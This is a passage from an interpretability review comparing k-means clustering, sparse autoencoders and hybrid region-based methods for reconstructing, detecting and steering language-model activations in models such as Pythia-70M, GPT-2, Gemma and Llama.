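K-means is a dictionary with only one active entry at a time, but in an informal comparison on two layers of Pythia-70M, it reconstructed activations about as well as basic SAEs. With about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, it explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance, while better SAEs often exceeded 90 percent. The first version of the comparison had reported up to 90 percent for k-means, level with SAEs that use more than 100 active entries, but readers found that it had defined variance explained differently for the two methods. After correcting this, the experimenter no longer considered the result evidence for or against SAEs.

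Another researcher tried the same thing on GPT-2 and explained 87 percent with 3,072 clusters, compared with about 95 percent for an SAE with 32 active entries. The SAE left less than half as much unexplained.

High scores for k-means are surprising at first, because one label carries very little information. Choosing among 16,384 clusters takes 14 bits. If the variance of Pythia-70M's activations were spread evenly over their 512 dimensions, in the shape of a bell curve, 14 bits could explain at most

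1 − 2^(−2 × 14/512) ≈ 0.04

or 4 percent of it. The activations must therefore be very unevenly spread. They might form tight clusters, but a single dominant direction, like those that Delisle and Tan found, would have the same effect. If Pythia-70M has one, k-means could get most of its score by dividing up that direction, while its labels said little about the text. The comparison would be much more informative with the dominant direction removed.

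### What a single label leaves out

A partition has trouble with features that vary independently, because it always separates activations by their largest differences first. Rumbelow gives the example of a word for a colour, whose activation might depend strongly on the colour, less on the language of the sentence and least on the word's grammatical role. Suppose we write these as three numbers: 3 or −3 for red or blue, 2 or −2 for French or English, and 1 or −1 for noun or adjective. Two activations that differ only in colour are 6 apart, two that differ only in language are 4 apart, and two that differ only in role are 2 apart. Leader clustering then gives:

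| Threshold | Regions | What each region contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | One colour |
| 3 | 4 | One colour in one language |
| 1 | 8 | One colour in one language and one role |

A sparse dictionary can give language its own direction, but clustering doesn't produce a region for French at any threshold. To detect French, someone would have to notice that several regions share it. Moving an English activation towards the mean of the "red French" region would also make it redder.

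Rumbelow found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B with 300 short prompts that contained a number, a colour in brackets and then a second colour. A coarse partition had three regions, one for each final colour, and a finer one had six, one for each ordered pair. Neither had a region for the bracketed colour alone. With three regions, however, the second-nearest region to an activation was always the one for prompts ending in its bracketed colour. The full list of distances therefore contained information that the single label omitted, although it did not express the activation as a sum.

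For real text, she measured the loss by training classifiers to predict properties such as topic or sentiment from the share of a text's tokens in each region. With 203 regions, the classifiers were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for classifiers that used the average activation. With 20,295 regions, they reached 90.5 percent of the average-activation classifiers' accuracy, which means they were wrong on about 13 percent of texts instead of 4 percent. This comparison didn't include an SAE, and the outcome of such comparisons can depend on the baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that SAE classifiers looked good against a baseline that used only a text's last token, but less so when Kantamneni and colleagues used a baseline that learned how to weigh all the tokens.

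Critics of clustering worry that the same problem affects more abstract concepts. Clustering might produce one region for happiness with sunshine and another for happiness with food, but none for happiness itself. Defenders reply that the network may really have two separate representations of happiness, in which case a method that combined them would impose our own idea of the concept. Either could be true. An experimenter could look for a single direction that makes the output happier in both kinds of text. Whether such a direction exists doesn't depend on how the activations were grouped.

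Large sparse dictionaries also tend to favour entries that combine features. But a dictionary with few entries can represent features separately, which a partition of any size cannot do.

### Steering against simple baselines

A feature that detects a concept well may not steer the model well. On AxBench, using labelled texts to choose SAE entries raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157 out of 2. Adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept gave a steering score of 0.239. Rumbelow's detection result is therefore weak evidence of how well her regions would steer.

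In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the SAEs did badly mainly because their entries had poor labels. They relabelled entries of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, an entry got the tag "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and few in other posts. They kept the 50 best entry-tag pairs from each site and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several sites, the entries then steered about as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices to its weights, did in AxBench. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better.

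The comparison favors SAEs because it starts from concepts for which the dictionary has a good entry. Tags are also simpler than AxBench's descriptions, and prompting improved with them too. Still, the result shows that the dictionaries contain many effective directions that the original labels did not identify. SAEs with more active entries also steered about as well as the sparsest ones, which bears on how much sparsity matters.

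*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, August 2026) is less favourable. It examines AION-1, a model trained on images and catalogues of galaxies. One of the model's inputs is a map of where the survey's software detected an object. When Kendiukhov shifted this map by 25 pixels without changing the image, the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness collapsed. He then tried to restore the estimate by adding a direction to the activations halfway through the encoder.

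He trained 15 SAEs in three sizes, with different sparsity levels and seeds. He used each SAE to build a direction from the entries that were much more active with the correct map than with the shifted one. All the directions had the same length. The table shows how much of the lost brightness each method restored.

| Direction | Brightness restored |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 13.4% |
| SAE entries, median of 15 | 52.2% |
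| SAE entries, range | 26.0% to 74.7% |
| Difference between averages | 64.3% |
| Principal components | 68.1% to 73.4% |

Thirteen of the 15 SAEs did worse than the difference between averages, which takes one subtraction to compute. Three SAEs that differed only in their seed restored 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 percent. This 18.4-point spread is larger than the 12-point gap between the median SAE and the difference between averages, so a study with one seed could have reached either conclusion. Reconstruction quality did not help in choosing an SAE. The one that reconstructed best restored 53.5 percent, and the one that steered best reconstructed worse than average and used only 10.5 percent of its entries.

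The task suited the simple baseline, because Kendiukhov knew which contrast he was looking for and had examples of both sides. He also chose SAE entries by when they were active, which Arad and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what an entry does. Choosing them by effect might have narrowed the gap. The SAE was much better at compressing the activations. With 32 active entries, it left 3.2 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 24.2 percent for 32 principal components. The sparse assumption therefore helped with compression here, but not with control. The study did not include clusters.

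### Directions inside clusters

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by assigning an activation to a cluster and then describing how it differs from the cluster's centre. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, 256 clusters with 16 directions each captured 84.0 percent of the variance in new activations. A single set of 256 directions for all activations captured 74.5 percent, even though it used 16 times as many numbers per activation.

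Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, built such a model on a large scale for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They describe an activation in region k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions that belong to that region, and z says how far the activation lies along each. They started the centres from k-means and then trained centres and directions together, with up to 32,000 regions. Some regions covered a single word, such as "National", with directions for the contexts in which it appears. Others covered a broad subject such as films, with directions for genres. A concept as broad as emotion took up several neighbouring regions.

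The method steers a model by moving an activation part of the way towards a region's centre. In most settings this scored higher than steering with SAE entries, typically about twice as high. The method also beat SAEs at locating the variables that a model uses in known tasks, and it was often close to distributed alignment search, which needs labelled examples. These results are a better reason to take clusters seriously than the AxBench detection score, because they come from changing activations and observing the effect.

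However, the combination does not determine which features are right. Within a region, rotating the ten directions together leaves the fit unchanged, so only the space they span is meaningful. The combination also represents widespread features inefficiently. If French text appears in a thousand regions, each region needs its own direction for French, and nothing in the model links those directions, whereas a dictionary can use the same entry every time.
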